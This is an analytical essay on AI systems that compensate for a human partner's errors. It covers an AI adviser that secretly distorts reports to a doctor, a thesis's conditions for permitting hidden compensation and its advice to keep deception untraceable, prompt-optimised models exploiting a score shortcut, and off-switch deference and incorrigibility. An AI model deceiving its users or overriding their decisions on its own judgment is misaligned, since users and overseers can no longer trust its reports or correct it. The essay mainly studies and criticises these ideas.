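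The pair succeeded in 97.18 per cent of rounds when B kept learning and 77.66 per cent when it stopped. In the last 1,000 rounds the success rates did not differ significantly, so A had learned to work with a partner that could no longer change. A's signal matched its hidden number 87.79 per cent of the time in the control condition and 79.64 per cent in the other. Swaminathan concludes that A learned to compensate for B's bias.

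Theory predicts this recovery, since a partner that has stopped learning is a fixed part of A's environment. But the changed signals don't show that A corrected an error, because any one-to-one code can earn the maximum in this game. For example, A can signal its number honestly while B answers with 10 minus the signal, or A can signal 10 minus its number while B repeats the signal. If the numbers run from 0 to 10, only one of the roughly 40 million such codes is honest.

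Suppose the hidden number is always 1, 2 or 3, and B has stopped learning and always answers signals 1, 2 and 3 with 9, 7 and 8. A can win every round by sending signal 3 when its number is 2 and signal 2 when its number is 3. B's answer of 7 to signal 2 is a mistake only if that signal has to mean a hidden 2, which the rules don't require. But if B answered 9, 8 and 8, no signal would produce the 7 that A needs when its number is 3, and the pair would keep losing those rounds. The pair did about as well as the control pair by the end, so B's fixed answers probably had few missing answers of this kind.

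The match rates are also hard to interpret. Two learners that start with no knowledge have no reason to prefer the honest code, and with 11 numbers an arbitrary code would match the hidden number about one time in 11. Something in the simulation must have favoured honest signals, but Swaminathan doesn't explain what. About one signal in eight was false even in the control condition, where B had no bias to correct, so only the extra 8 percentage points could be a response to the bias. Swaminathan reports an infinite odds ratio for this comparison, but the percentages in the thesis give about 1.8.

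With a small change, the game could test whether A compensates for B's errors. The experimenter could let both agents settle on the honest code, then make B add 1 to every answer. B's answer falls by 1 when the signal rises by 1, so A would have to signal one more than its hidden number to offset the error. If A's signals rose by 1 and came back down when the error ended, A would have compensated. A couldn't compensate when its hidden number was the highest, because it would have no higher signal to send.

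The thesis's one-step example, in which a system learns to exaggerate symptoms to a clinician who undertreats, is more a calculation than an experiment. Swaminathan fixes the clinician's error and the reward for each report in advance, so the example tests only whether the learning rule moves towards the higher reward. The thesis gives the gradient as 2.5p, where p is the probability of exaggerating, but the correct derivative is 2.5p(1 − p). Both are positive, so the system still learns to exaggerate, but with the correct derivative it learns more slowly as p approaches 1. If it starts at p = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches 0.9 after about 50 updates and 0.99 after more than 400.

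### A signalling game with an impossible probability

Swaminathan and Danks also write that compensation is provably optimal in a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the other tries to infer it from the first player's message. In their game, which uses hypothetical payoffs, an AI is honest with probability 0.6 and otherwise deceptive. It gives the user either plain data or a recommendation. The user doesn't know whether the AI is honest, and either follows the message or ignores it.

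| Message and response | Honest AI's payoff | Deceptive AI's payoff | User's payoff if the AI is honest | User's payoff if the AI is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain data, followed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Plain data, ignored | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Recommendation, followed | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Recommendation, ignored | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the published equilibrium, both types of AI randomise. The honest type makes a recommendation 117 times in 118, and the deceptive type does so 44 times in 59. Each type will randomise only if both messages give it the same expected payoff. Let x be the probability that the user follows plain data, and y the probability that the user follows a recommendation. The conditions for the honest and deceptive types are then

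0.5 + 1.5x = 0.7 − 0.1y

0.2 + 0.8x = 0.7 − 0.3y

The only solution is x = 1/37 and y = 59/37. A probability can't be greater than 1, so the published equilibrium is impossible.

With the same payoffs, the game has two equilibrium outcomes. In the first, both types give plain data and the user follows it. Because both types send the same message, the user still thinks the AI is honest with probability 0.6, and following plain data is better whenever that probability is above 1/21. The honest type earns 2 and the deceptive type earns 1. Neither could earn more than 0.7 by making a recommendation.

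In the second outcome, both types make recommendations and the user ignores them, because following one is better only if the AI is honest with probability above 2/3. Both types earn 0.7. They will both keep making recommendations only if the user is likely to ignore plain data too, which requires the user to think that an AI giving plain data has at most a 1 in 21 chance of being honest.

This suspicion is hard to justify. The honest type would gain by switching to plain data if the user followed it more than about 13 per cent of the time, whereas the deceptive type would need the user to follow it more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Because the honest type has more reason to switch, unexpected plain data should make the user less suspicious. If it does, the user follows the data and the second outcome no longer holds. The first outcome, in which the AI gives plain data, is also better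 for the user and both types of AI.

Neither outcome tests whether the AI compensates for a user's mistake, because the user always responds optimally given their beliefs. The same payoffs can test this if the user has a bad habit of always ignoring plain data but responds sensibly to recommendations. Both types of AI then do better by giving recommendations, which the user sensibly ignores too. If the AI kept giving plain data, the habit would cut the user's average payoff from 1.32 to 0.16. Switching to recommendations raises it to 0.36. The AI's best policy therefore changes and recovers about a sixth of the user's loss, and the AI doesn't need to deceive anyone.

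### Learners whose partners contribute less

In *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game*, López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mira (2024) provide clearer evidence that the task determines the direction of the response. They trained pairs of bandit learners to choose what percentage of their time to spend on a shared task. Each learner's output is the time it spends on the task multiplied by its skill. Its reward is the square of the time it keeps for itself, multiplied by a grade for the team's output, so each learner benefits when the other does more of the work.

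In the additive task, the team's output is the sum of the two outputs. In another task, it depends almost entirely on the lower output, as with the flood wall. The table shows how much time a learner with a skill of 0.9 and its partner spent on each task after 50,000 rounds of training with medium-difficulty grading.

| Partner's skill | Additive task: agent's time | Additive task: partner's time | Weakest-link task: agent's time | Weakest-link task: partner's time |
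|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 32% | 32% | 58% | 58% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 27% | 55% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 16% | 45% | 72% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 0% | 23% | 59% |

As the partner becomes less skilled, the agent works more on the additive task and less on the weakest-link task. In the additive task, an equally skilled partner contributes about 2.9 units and the least skilled partner contributes nothing. The agent makes up about nine-tenths of the difference by raising its own output from 2.9 to 5.5. In the weakest-link task, the agent's output falls from 5.2 to 2.1 as the partner's falls from 5.2 to 1.8.

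In a third task, the team's output depends almost entirely on the higher contribution. When the partner's skill is 0.5, the agent spends 61 per cent of its time on the task and the partner does nothing. Reducing the partner's skill to 0.3 doesn't change how much time either spends on the task. So when a partner is less skilled, the same kind of learner can work more, less or the same amount, depending on how the task combines their contributions.

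The weaker partners in this experiment have less skill but still learn to choose their effort well, so their low contributions aren't mistakes. But a partner affects the agent's reward only through the amount it contributes, so the cause of a low contribution doesn't change the agent's best response. For example, the agent should also work about 61 per cent of the time on the additive task if its partner is highly skilled but refuses to work. The learned results are close to the theoretical ones. Across 140 combinations of skills, tasks and grading, the predicted equilibrium accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in team output.

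Because both partners are learning, the agent's extra work also affects how little its partner does. In the additive task, a learner with skill 0.3 works 64 per cent of the time with an equally weak partner, but not at all with the strongest one. In the weakest-link task, the same learner works 29 per cent of the time with an equally weak partner and 59 per cent with the strongest. The stronger partner no longer limits the output, so each unit of the weaker partner's work adds more. López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues compare this to the Köhler effect, in which weaker members of human teams work harder on a difficult task than their solo performance would suggest.

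The grading rule can also shift work from one partner to the other. Under the gradual grading used in the table, a learner with a skill of 0.3 spends 20 per cent of its time on the additive task when its partner's skill is 0.7. When López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues replaced this with a strict pass mark of 5 units, the weaker learner stopped contributing, so its partner had to spend at least 71 per cent of its time on the task for the team to pass. The weaker learner also stopped contributing in every other pair whose skills differed by 0.4 or more.

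### People who expect a poor partner

Psychologists call this kind of extra effort social compensation. The opposite tendency, to do less in a group than alone, is called social loafing. López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues summarise the research as showing that people are more likely to work harder in a group if they expect the others to do too little for the group to succeed and if the task matters to them.

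The best-known evidence comes from Williams and Karau's *Social Loafing and Social Compensation* (1991). In three experiments, participants came up with ideas that were counted either towards a group total or separately for each person. The first experiment used participants' general trust in others as a measure of what they expected from a co-worker. In the other two, the co-worker was an accomplice who told participants how hard he planned to work or how good he was at the task. Participants who expected little from the co-worker worked harder when their ideas counted towards a group total than when they counted separately. The third experiment also varied how meaningful the task seemed, and the effect disappeared when the task seemed unimportant.

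Payoffs can explain this pattern. If every idea were equally valuable, a weak co-worker would give a participant no reason to produce more. A weak co-worker matters if the group needs a certain number of ideas, or if early ideas are worth more than later ones. Even then, extra work is worthwhile only for someone who cares enough about the result, which fits the finding that participants didn't compensate on unimportant tasks. The experiments didn't measure how much participants valued the group's total, so they can't establish whether participants chose the best level of effort.

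The participants also responded to what they expected a co-worker to do, which may differ from what the co-worker did. They compensated by doing more of the same work, not by distorting a report to change someone else's decision. Swaminathan and Danks use social compensation as a human parallel to their diagnostic system's behaviour, but they acknowledge that others could see the compensation in the human studies. An AI system's adjustments may be harder to notice. Social compensation is also associated with low trust, but we can't infer from this how people would respond to help they didn't know they were getting.

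People don't always make up for a weak partner. In the minimum-effort experiments Crawford describes, most students in large groups lowered their effort to the minimum when effort cost money. Those experiments differ from Williams and Karau's in many ways besides the payoffs, including group size, repetition and cash rewards, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the payoffs.

Fehr and Tyran made a more controlled comparison in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2008). Participants set prices in an experimental market, and the researchers then announced a monetary change that called for new prices but left the real incentives the same. Some participants were slow to adjust because they focused on the money amounts or stayed close to the old prices. The group reached the new equilibrium very quickly when prices were strategic substitutes, but when they were complements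 it adjusted slowly and participants lost more during the adjustment.

This is what the payoff view predicts for a group in which some people make mistakes. But participants' expectations were also considerably more rational when prices were substitutes, so the faster adjustment could be due partly to people making fewer mistakes, as well as to others offsetting the rest. The experiment shows how the two kinds of payoff affect a whole group but doesn't measure how one person responds to a particular mistake.

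### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues used a simplified *Overcooked* kitchen to compare agents trained with copies of themselves against agents trained with a model of human play. Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but much worse than the other agents when the partner was a model of human play. A study with real people found a weaker version of the same pattern. When a planning algorithm replaced the trained agent, taking the human into account helped only if the planner had the exact model of the human it was playing with.

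These 2019 results show that the best policy in the kitchen depends on the partner, but they don't show that the better agents were compensating for human mistakes. Agents that practised with human-like partners may have scored higher with people partly because they had learned habits such as which way people walk round a counter, where they put onions and when they wait. Someone who walks anticlockwise isn't making a mistake, but will keep bumping into an agent that expects everyone to walk clockwise.

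More recent experiments partly separate these explanations. When Albatross serves a soup because its partner seems unreliable, it is compensating by taking over a specific job that the partner is likely to neglect. Lauffer and colleagues' 2025 experiment illustrates the other explanation, since the strong agent scored low because the agents' routes clashed, not because its partner made a mistake.

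The kitchens also differ in how much an agent can compensate for a weak partner. If each cook can reach everything, the agent can finish a soup alone when its partner is slow. It can't do this in a kitchen where a counter separates the cooks and only the partner can reach the onions. Averaging results across kitchens can hide this difference. To measure how much an agent compensates, a researcher could make a scripted cook neglect a single job at a known rate, then count how often the agent takes over that job in each kitchen. Total scores would show whether taking over was worth the time.

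### Language models that have to work for each other

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests 18 language models in a game where each agent has to give up some of its own payoff to help another. In the two-player version, each agent has a list of options with visible scores, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by making a query that reduces its own payoff by 0.10. An agent that doesn't query can earn 0.35 by answering an easy question of its own. An agent that queries can post a warning on a shared board. Each agent then picks an option. It earns 0.15 for picking the best safe one, and 0.50 more if both agents do so.

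Suppose an agent cares only about its own payoff, warnings always get through, and an agent without a warning picks the unsafe option because that option has the highest visible score. Querying lowers the agent's payoff by 0.45, which is the fee plus the lost 0.35. The agent gains the extra 0.50 only if its partner queries too. If the partner queries with probability e, querying is worthwhile when 0.50e > 0.45, or e > 0.90. An agent whose partner fails to query one time in eight (e = 0.875) should therefore stop querying. This is an extreme case of following, because the agent stops even though its partner usually queries.

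The threshold is much lower for an agent that wants to maximise the average payoff of the pair, because it also counts the 0.15 that its warning adds to the partner's payoff. A query then lowers the average payoff by 0.225 and raises it by 0.075 + 0.50e, so it is worthwhile when e is above 0.30. If the partner queries half the time, an agent that cares about the pair should keep working, while a selfish agent with the same partner should stop.

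Malenfant first let pairs of agents play the whole game at different query costs. When a query costs less than 0.30, the pair does better if both agents query, but a selfish agent should query only when the cost is below 0.15, even with a perfectly reliable partner. GPT-5.6 Sol queried 98.9 per cent of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70 per cent at 0.30 and 4.4 per cent at 0.40. Claude Opus 4.8 still queried 45.6 per cent of the time at 0.30. Both models therefore stopped helping closer to the pair's threshold of 0.30 than to the selfish agent's threshold of 0.15.

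Fable 5, by contrast, queried 55.6 per cent of the time when queries were free and 5.6 per cent at a cost of 0.15, and its pairs never succeeded at any of the costs tested. Muse Spark 1.1 also queried less as the cost rose, but it often gave responses in an invalid format and earned nothing from the easy question. An agent can therefore help less because it has difficulty with the rules or because it judges that help is no longer worthwhile.

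To isolate the incentive, Malenfant then used scripted partners that always did their part, and varied both the query cost and the agent's share of the team reward. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra started querying at close to the share where querying became profitable for them. They missed that share by an average of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively, where an equal share is 0.50. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 queried more than half the time at every share tested.

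Some models helped even when doing so reduced their own payoff. Fable 5 queried in 97.9 per cent of these cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. Both correctly answered every question about which choice had the higher payoff, so understanding the payoffs was not enough to make them act on them. In their written reasons, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to keeping the other agent from an unsafe choice.

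Because the scripted partners never failed, this experiment doesn't test how the models respond to an unreliable partner. The threshold of 0.90 follows from the payoffs, and testing it would require partners who query, say, 80, 90 and 100 per cent of the time. If a model kept querying with the 80 per cent partner, the experimenter would also need to find out whether it had misjudged the partner or was acting to benefit the pair.

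A higher team score doesn't show that agents have learned to help each other either. Malenfant used an automated method to improve the models' prompts based on the score. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 per cent, but its use of queries fell from 51.1 to 0.3 per cent. The improved prompts relied on the option with the highest visible score always being the unsafe one. With the same prompts, team success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed this pattern, and to zero when the option with the lowest visible score became the unsafe one. With its original prompt, the model succeeded 89.1 per cent of the time in the first of these versions and 100 per cent in the second.

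Agents may thus find a shortcut that lets them do without a partner's help, and this can't be detected from the score alone. Malenfant then trained prompts on sets of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so that no visible pattern could solve them all. During training, the method credited a query only if it led to a better result than acting without one. With the resulting prompts, Muse Spark 1.1 queried and succeeded every time in all three versions of the game. Fixing what an agent has learned and then changing one feature would also work for studying mistakes, with the partner's error as the feature changed.

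### A model that answers a rival in kind

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), language models acted as rival firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. With two firms, each unit earns 15 minus their total output. If both firms play the best response to each other, each produces 5 units and earns 25. If they cooperate, each can produce 3.75 units and earn about 28. The models started at 5 units each and lowered their output to 3.75 over five rounds, with one reducing its output first and the other following.

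The researchers then forced one firm's output up to 5.625. Outputs are substitutes in this game, so a firm's best response in a single round, (15 − b)/2, falls as its rival's output b rises. The best response to 5.625 is about 4.7, but the model raised its output from 3.75 to 5. When the researchers cut the rival's output to 2.5, the model went back to 3.75, although the single-round best response was 6.25. Both times, the model's output moved in the same direction as its rival's.

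Yao and colleagues interpret this as retaliation followed by forgiveness. That pattern makes sense if the model is acting to influence what its rival does later, because the single-round calculation then leaves out part of the payoff. Behaviour in the last round supports this explanation. With no future cooperation to protect, a model produced 5.25, the single-round best response to an output of 4.5.

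The forced increase broke the earlier cooperation, so the test shows how the model responds to a rival that seems to be exploiting it. A rival that overproduced by accident would look the same for a round, and retaliation could then set off a series of cuts and increases that neither firm wanted. The instructions may also explain some of the behaviour. When Yao and colleagues told models to maximise only the current round's payoff, the models played best responses and ended up at the less profitable equilibrium. Their cooperative prompt for a similar bidding game explained the benefits of cooperating and told the model to match low bids and punish exploitation.

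## Who decides what counts as a mistake

The doctor who adds 2 to every report is suboptimal only by some measure of the right treatment. An adviser who subtracts 2 assumes its own measure is correct and the doctor falls short of it. But the doctor could have any of several reasons for adding 2.

Suppose the adviser's tests put a patient's severity at 6. If the doctor wants to treat for the true severity but misreads the scale, a report of 4 gives both patient and doctor what they want. If the doctor enjoys surgery and so wants to treat for 2 more than the true severity, a report of 4 still helps the patient but overrides the doctor. If the doctor's examination found something the tests miss, the true severity may be 8. In that case an honest report would have led to the right treatment, and a report of 4 causes undertreatment. Each loss in the table is the squared difference between the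 treatment given and either the best treatment for the patient or the one the doctor wants.

| Why the doctor adds 2 | Patient's loss, honest report | Patient's loss, report lowered by 2 | Doctor's loss, honest report | Doctor's loss, report lowered by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the scale | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Enjoys surgery | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Knows more than the tests show | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

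An adviser that learns only from patient outcomes will stop correcting the better-informed doctor, but it can't distinguish a doctor who misreads the scale from one who enjoys surgery. An adviser that learns only from the doctor's satisfaction can't distinguish the doctor who enjoys surgery from the better-informed one. If the hospital scores treatments against the adviser's own test results, all three doctors look equally mistaken, and the adviser learns to correct them all.

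If an adviser can't tell whether a doctor is misreading the scale or knows more than it does, it should subtract the average error, as with any uncertain bias. If the two explanations are equally likely, it should subtract 1.

### Letting the other party decide

An agent that is unsure whether its partner is wrong can leave the decision to the partner. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when this is worthwhile. In the game, a robot can take an action worth U to a human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows U.

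If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is never less than the robot could get by deciding alone. Waiting is worth more than deciding alone if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The robot then has reason to treat the human's use of the switch as evidence that the action was bad.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability ¾ and −10 otherwise. Acting at once averages 5, while waiting for a perfect human averages 7.5. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting averages 7.5 − 10e, so the gain from waiting is 2.5 − 10e. This gain shrinks as the human becomes less reliable and disappears when e reaches ¼, which is also how often the robot would be wrong if it acted alone. If the robot were certain that the action was worth 10, it would lose by waiting for anyone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues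 give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool.

They also derive a general condition for a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and let C be the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. Waiting is strictly best if and only if

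σ² × E[π′(U)] > |μ| × Pr(C)

The left side is larger when the robot is less certain and when the human's approval depends more strongly on the action's value. The right side is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. In the model of an imperfect human, the probability that the human approves an action of value U is π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). As β grows, this probability approaches one half whatever the action is worth, and the left side falls towards zero.

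An agent's model of its partner therefore affects whether it can learn from being overruled. If the agent assumes that its partner follows advice with a fixed probability, however good the advice is, it can't learn anything about the advice from a refusal. A robot that models the human this way never gains by waiting for the human's decision, because choosing randomly between acting and switching off can't be better on average than the better of the two.

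Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the analysis to a series of orders. They prove that the best robot always obeys if and only if the human is rational. With an imperfect human, a robot that infers the human's preferences from many orders can eventually do better than one that always obeys. But if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot obeys too little and can do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues suggest including too many considerations rather than too few.

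*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm a faulty model can do. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human orders. This loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, and since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected payoff is negative whatever the human does. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot judges the order to shut down to be a mistake. If the robot has to obey the switch and can't avoid it, the human can secure an average of 0.9.

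Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that deference can fail even without a programming error. Suppose an assistant could book a hotel for Alice and thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking averages 40, and asking first averages 40.5 if her answer always reflects her preference. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that it doesn't, booking without asking is better. If the range is −40 to 60, booking without asking averages 10 and asking averages 18, so asking remains better until the error rate reaches about 31 per cent.

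The agent defers least when it is most confident, whether or not it has good reason to be. Neth points out that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly. But if human signals can mislead, designers have to get the agent's initial beliefs about those preferences right, which may be just as hard. Making the agent less certain than the evidence warrants would make it defer more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this also makes it less useful.

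Researchers also disagree about how to represent human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) objects to an earlier model in which an irrational human deliberately picks the worse option. In its own model, the human compares options with some random noise, and the robot must still be uncertain about the human's preferences to have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

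Each party may also know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

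| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should approve only on the new system, for an average of 1. The pair averages 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Running old code has a positive average payoff, and the worst outcome is a loss of 1. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its observations add nothing to the human's, and never needs to defer if the human's observations add nothing to its own. If a doctor has read an adviser's honest report and also examined the patient, the adviser's observations add nothing to the doctor's, so an adviser with the same goal should leave the treatment to the doctor.

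### When each side corrects for the other

An adviser who defers to a doctor who enjoys surgery accepts the extra surgery. If the adviser corrects for it instead, the doctor may compensate for the correction. Suppose the doctor wants to treat for T + d and the adviser wants treatment for T. If the doctor adds b and the adviser subtracts c, the patient receives treatment for T + b − c. The doctor's best response is b = c + d and the adviser's is c = b, and both can hold only if d is zero.

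If they take turns, starting from an honest report, each one's adjustment reaches nd by round n, as in the earlier example where the system subtracts 2, then 4, then 6. But the treatment only alternates between T + d and T. Swaminathan and Danks attribute such loops to users' frustration at repeatedly falling short of their own goals, which makes them try harder, so the system compensates more.

A limit on the reports stops the escalation but leaves both sides worse off than honest reporting would. Suppose severities are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and d is 2. Once every report is 0, the doctor can only treat everyone for 7, the average severity plus 2. The doctor's average loss is then 8.3, and the adviser's, by its own measure, is 12.3. If the adviser had reported honestly instead of compensating, the losses would have been 0 and 4.

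Penalizing distortion also lets the process settle. If the adviser incurs a penalty of c² for understating by c, its best response is to understate by b/2. With d at 2, the adjustments converge to an understatement of 2 and an addition of 4. The patient receives treatment for T + 2, just as with an honest report, so the adviser incurs the penalty without changing the treatment. The doctor can undo any distortion they expect and faces no penalty for doing so.

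Compensation keeps working only if the doctor stops adjusting, most likely because they haven't noticed it. This gives a designer a reason to hide it, and Swaminathan advises keeping any deceptive elements too subtle for the user to trace. But discovery can erase the benefit. Suppose the adviser understates by 2 for 100 patients, which reduces the total loss by at most 400. If the doctor then finds out and ignores all later reports, each new patient adds 8.3 to the loss compared with honest reporting, which cancels the entire reduction after 48 more patients.

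### Hidden or open correction

Swaminathan and Danks recognise these dangers, but argue that a designer may still build in compensation, even hidden or deceptive compensation, if five conditions hold:

1. Good evidence shows that the user's values harm particular people, who may include the user.
2. The designer can justifiably believe that a reasonable person in their position would consent if told in advance.
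3. The team's goal matters much more morally than the user's own goal, and the team can realistically achieve it.
4. The system compensates no more than it needs to.
5. The system actively limits the harm that the compensation does.

They present these conditions as sufficient but leave open whether compensation could be permissible without them. They add that a designer shouldn't use deception if there is another way to reach the moral goal.

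In the surgery example, the consent that matters is the patient's. Asking for it could reveal the plan, so the designer has to estimate what the patient would say. Swaminathan suggests checking whether the plan fits the patient's stated preferences and carries no more risk than the patient has accepted before.

Requiring good evidence protects the better-informed doctor only if the evidence comes from patient outcomes, because that doctor would appear biased on the adviser's own tests. Requiring minimal compensation is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. If the doctor keeps adjusting, the least compensation that achieves the goal grows by d every round, so the rule permits larger and larger distortions as long as they still work.

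The main objection is that hidden compensation violates the doctor's autonomy, because the doctor chooses a treatment, and is responsible for it, based on a false report. Swaminathan and Danks accept that this interferes with autonomy but argue that preventing harm to others can matter more. They also distinguish hidden compensation from paternalism, which restricts someone for their own good, because here the patient benefits rather than the doctor.

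That is a good argument for preventing unnecessary surgery, but it doesn't show that the hospital should do so secretly. Requiring a second opinion would restrict the doctor at least as much, but would let them argue their case. A false report can also mislead colleagues who read it and don't share the doctor's habit.

Swaminathan and Danks reply that other ways of reducing bias have often been ineffective. Swaminathan gives the example of doctors' duty to report colleagues, which has done little to reduce clinicians' biases. Swaminathan and Danks also argue that teaching the user raises ethical problems, because trying to change someone's values infringes their autonomy in a different way. The strength of the case for secrecy therefore depends largely on whether open methods would work in the particular hospital.

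Open correction helps reveal why the doctor adds 2. Suppose the adviser reports a severity of 6 and points out that the doctor usually treats for 2 more than the report. A doctor who has misread the scale can stop, and one who has found something on examination can say so. A doctor who enjoys surgery may carry on, but the hospital can then see the disagreement and settle it. Swaminathan accepts that transparency is usually enough when the user wants the best outcome for the people affected. Secrecy is therefore most useful with users who would resist an open correction, who are also the most likely to fight back if they discover a hidden one.

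*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) compares hidden and disclosed influence in a mathematical model. Simulated people copy successful strategies for sharing money, while a minority of artificial agents reward fairer behaviour. Under a wide range of conditions, the artificial agents can achieve the best outcomes without hiding what they are. In a second game, where players repeatedly choose whether to help each other, deception tends to make cooperation easier to encourage. The model leaves out what is lost if people discover the deception and reject the system.

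The recipient of an open warning also has to understand it as a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to lift an item from a high shelf. The lift is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is about to collapse, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Only the robot can detect the danger, and asking the human operator to review the plan reduces the payoff by 100. The lift is worth 49 on average, so an operator who goes by the average will approve it even when asked. A robot that expects this has no reason to ask, and goes ahead even when it knows the shelf will collapse. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the operator stops the lift when asked, and the team loses 100 instead of 840.
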